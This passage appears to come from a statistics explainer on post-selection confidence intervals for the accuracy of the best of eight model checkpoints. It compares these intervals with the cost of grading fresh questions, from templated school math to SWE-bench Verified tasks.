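| 10 | 76.6% to 85.7% | About 270 | 78.9% to 85.7% | About 480 |
| 25 | 78.9% to 85.7% | About 480 | 79.1% to 85.7% | About 500 |

When the winner leads by three questions and the correlation is 0.6, the conditional interval is about as long as one from testing the winner on 190 new questions. The lab has already run 4,000 evaluations to choose among its eight checkpoints, so those 190 would add less than 5%. When the lead is only one question, even Hu and Tang's 64-question audit would give a shorter interval than the conditional one.

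With a 25-question lead, the correction saves the lab from writing and grading about 500 fresh questions to match an interval it already has. That saving is small for school math problems generated from templates. It could be most of the work of the evaluation for tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, each of which needs a real software issue and working tests.

The comparison assumes that the lab disclosed every candidate and followed a fixed rule, which only the conditional interval requires.
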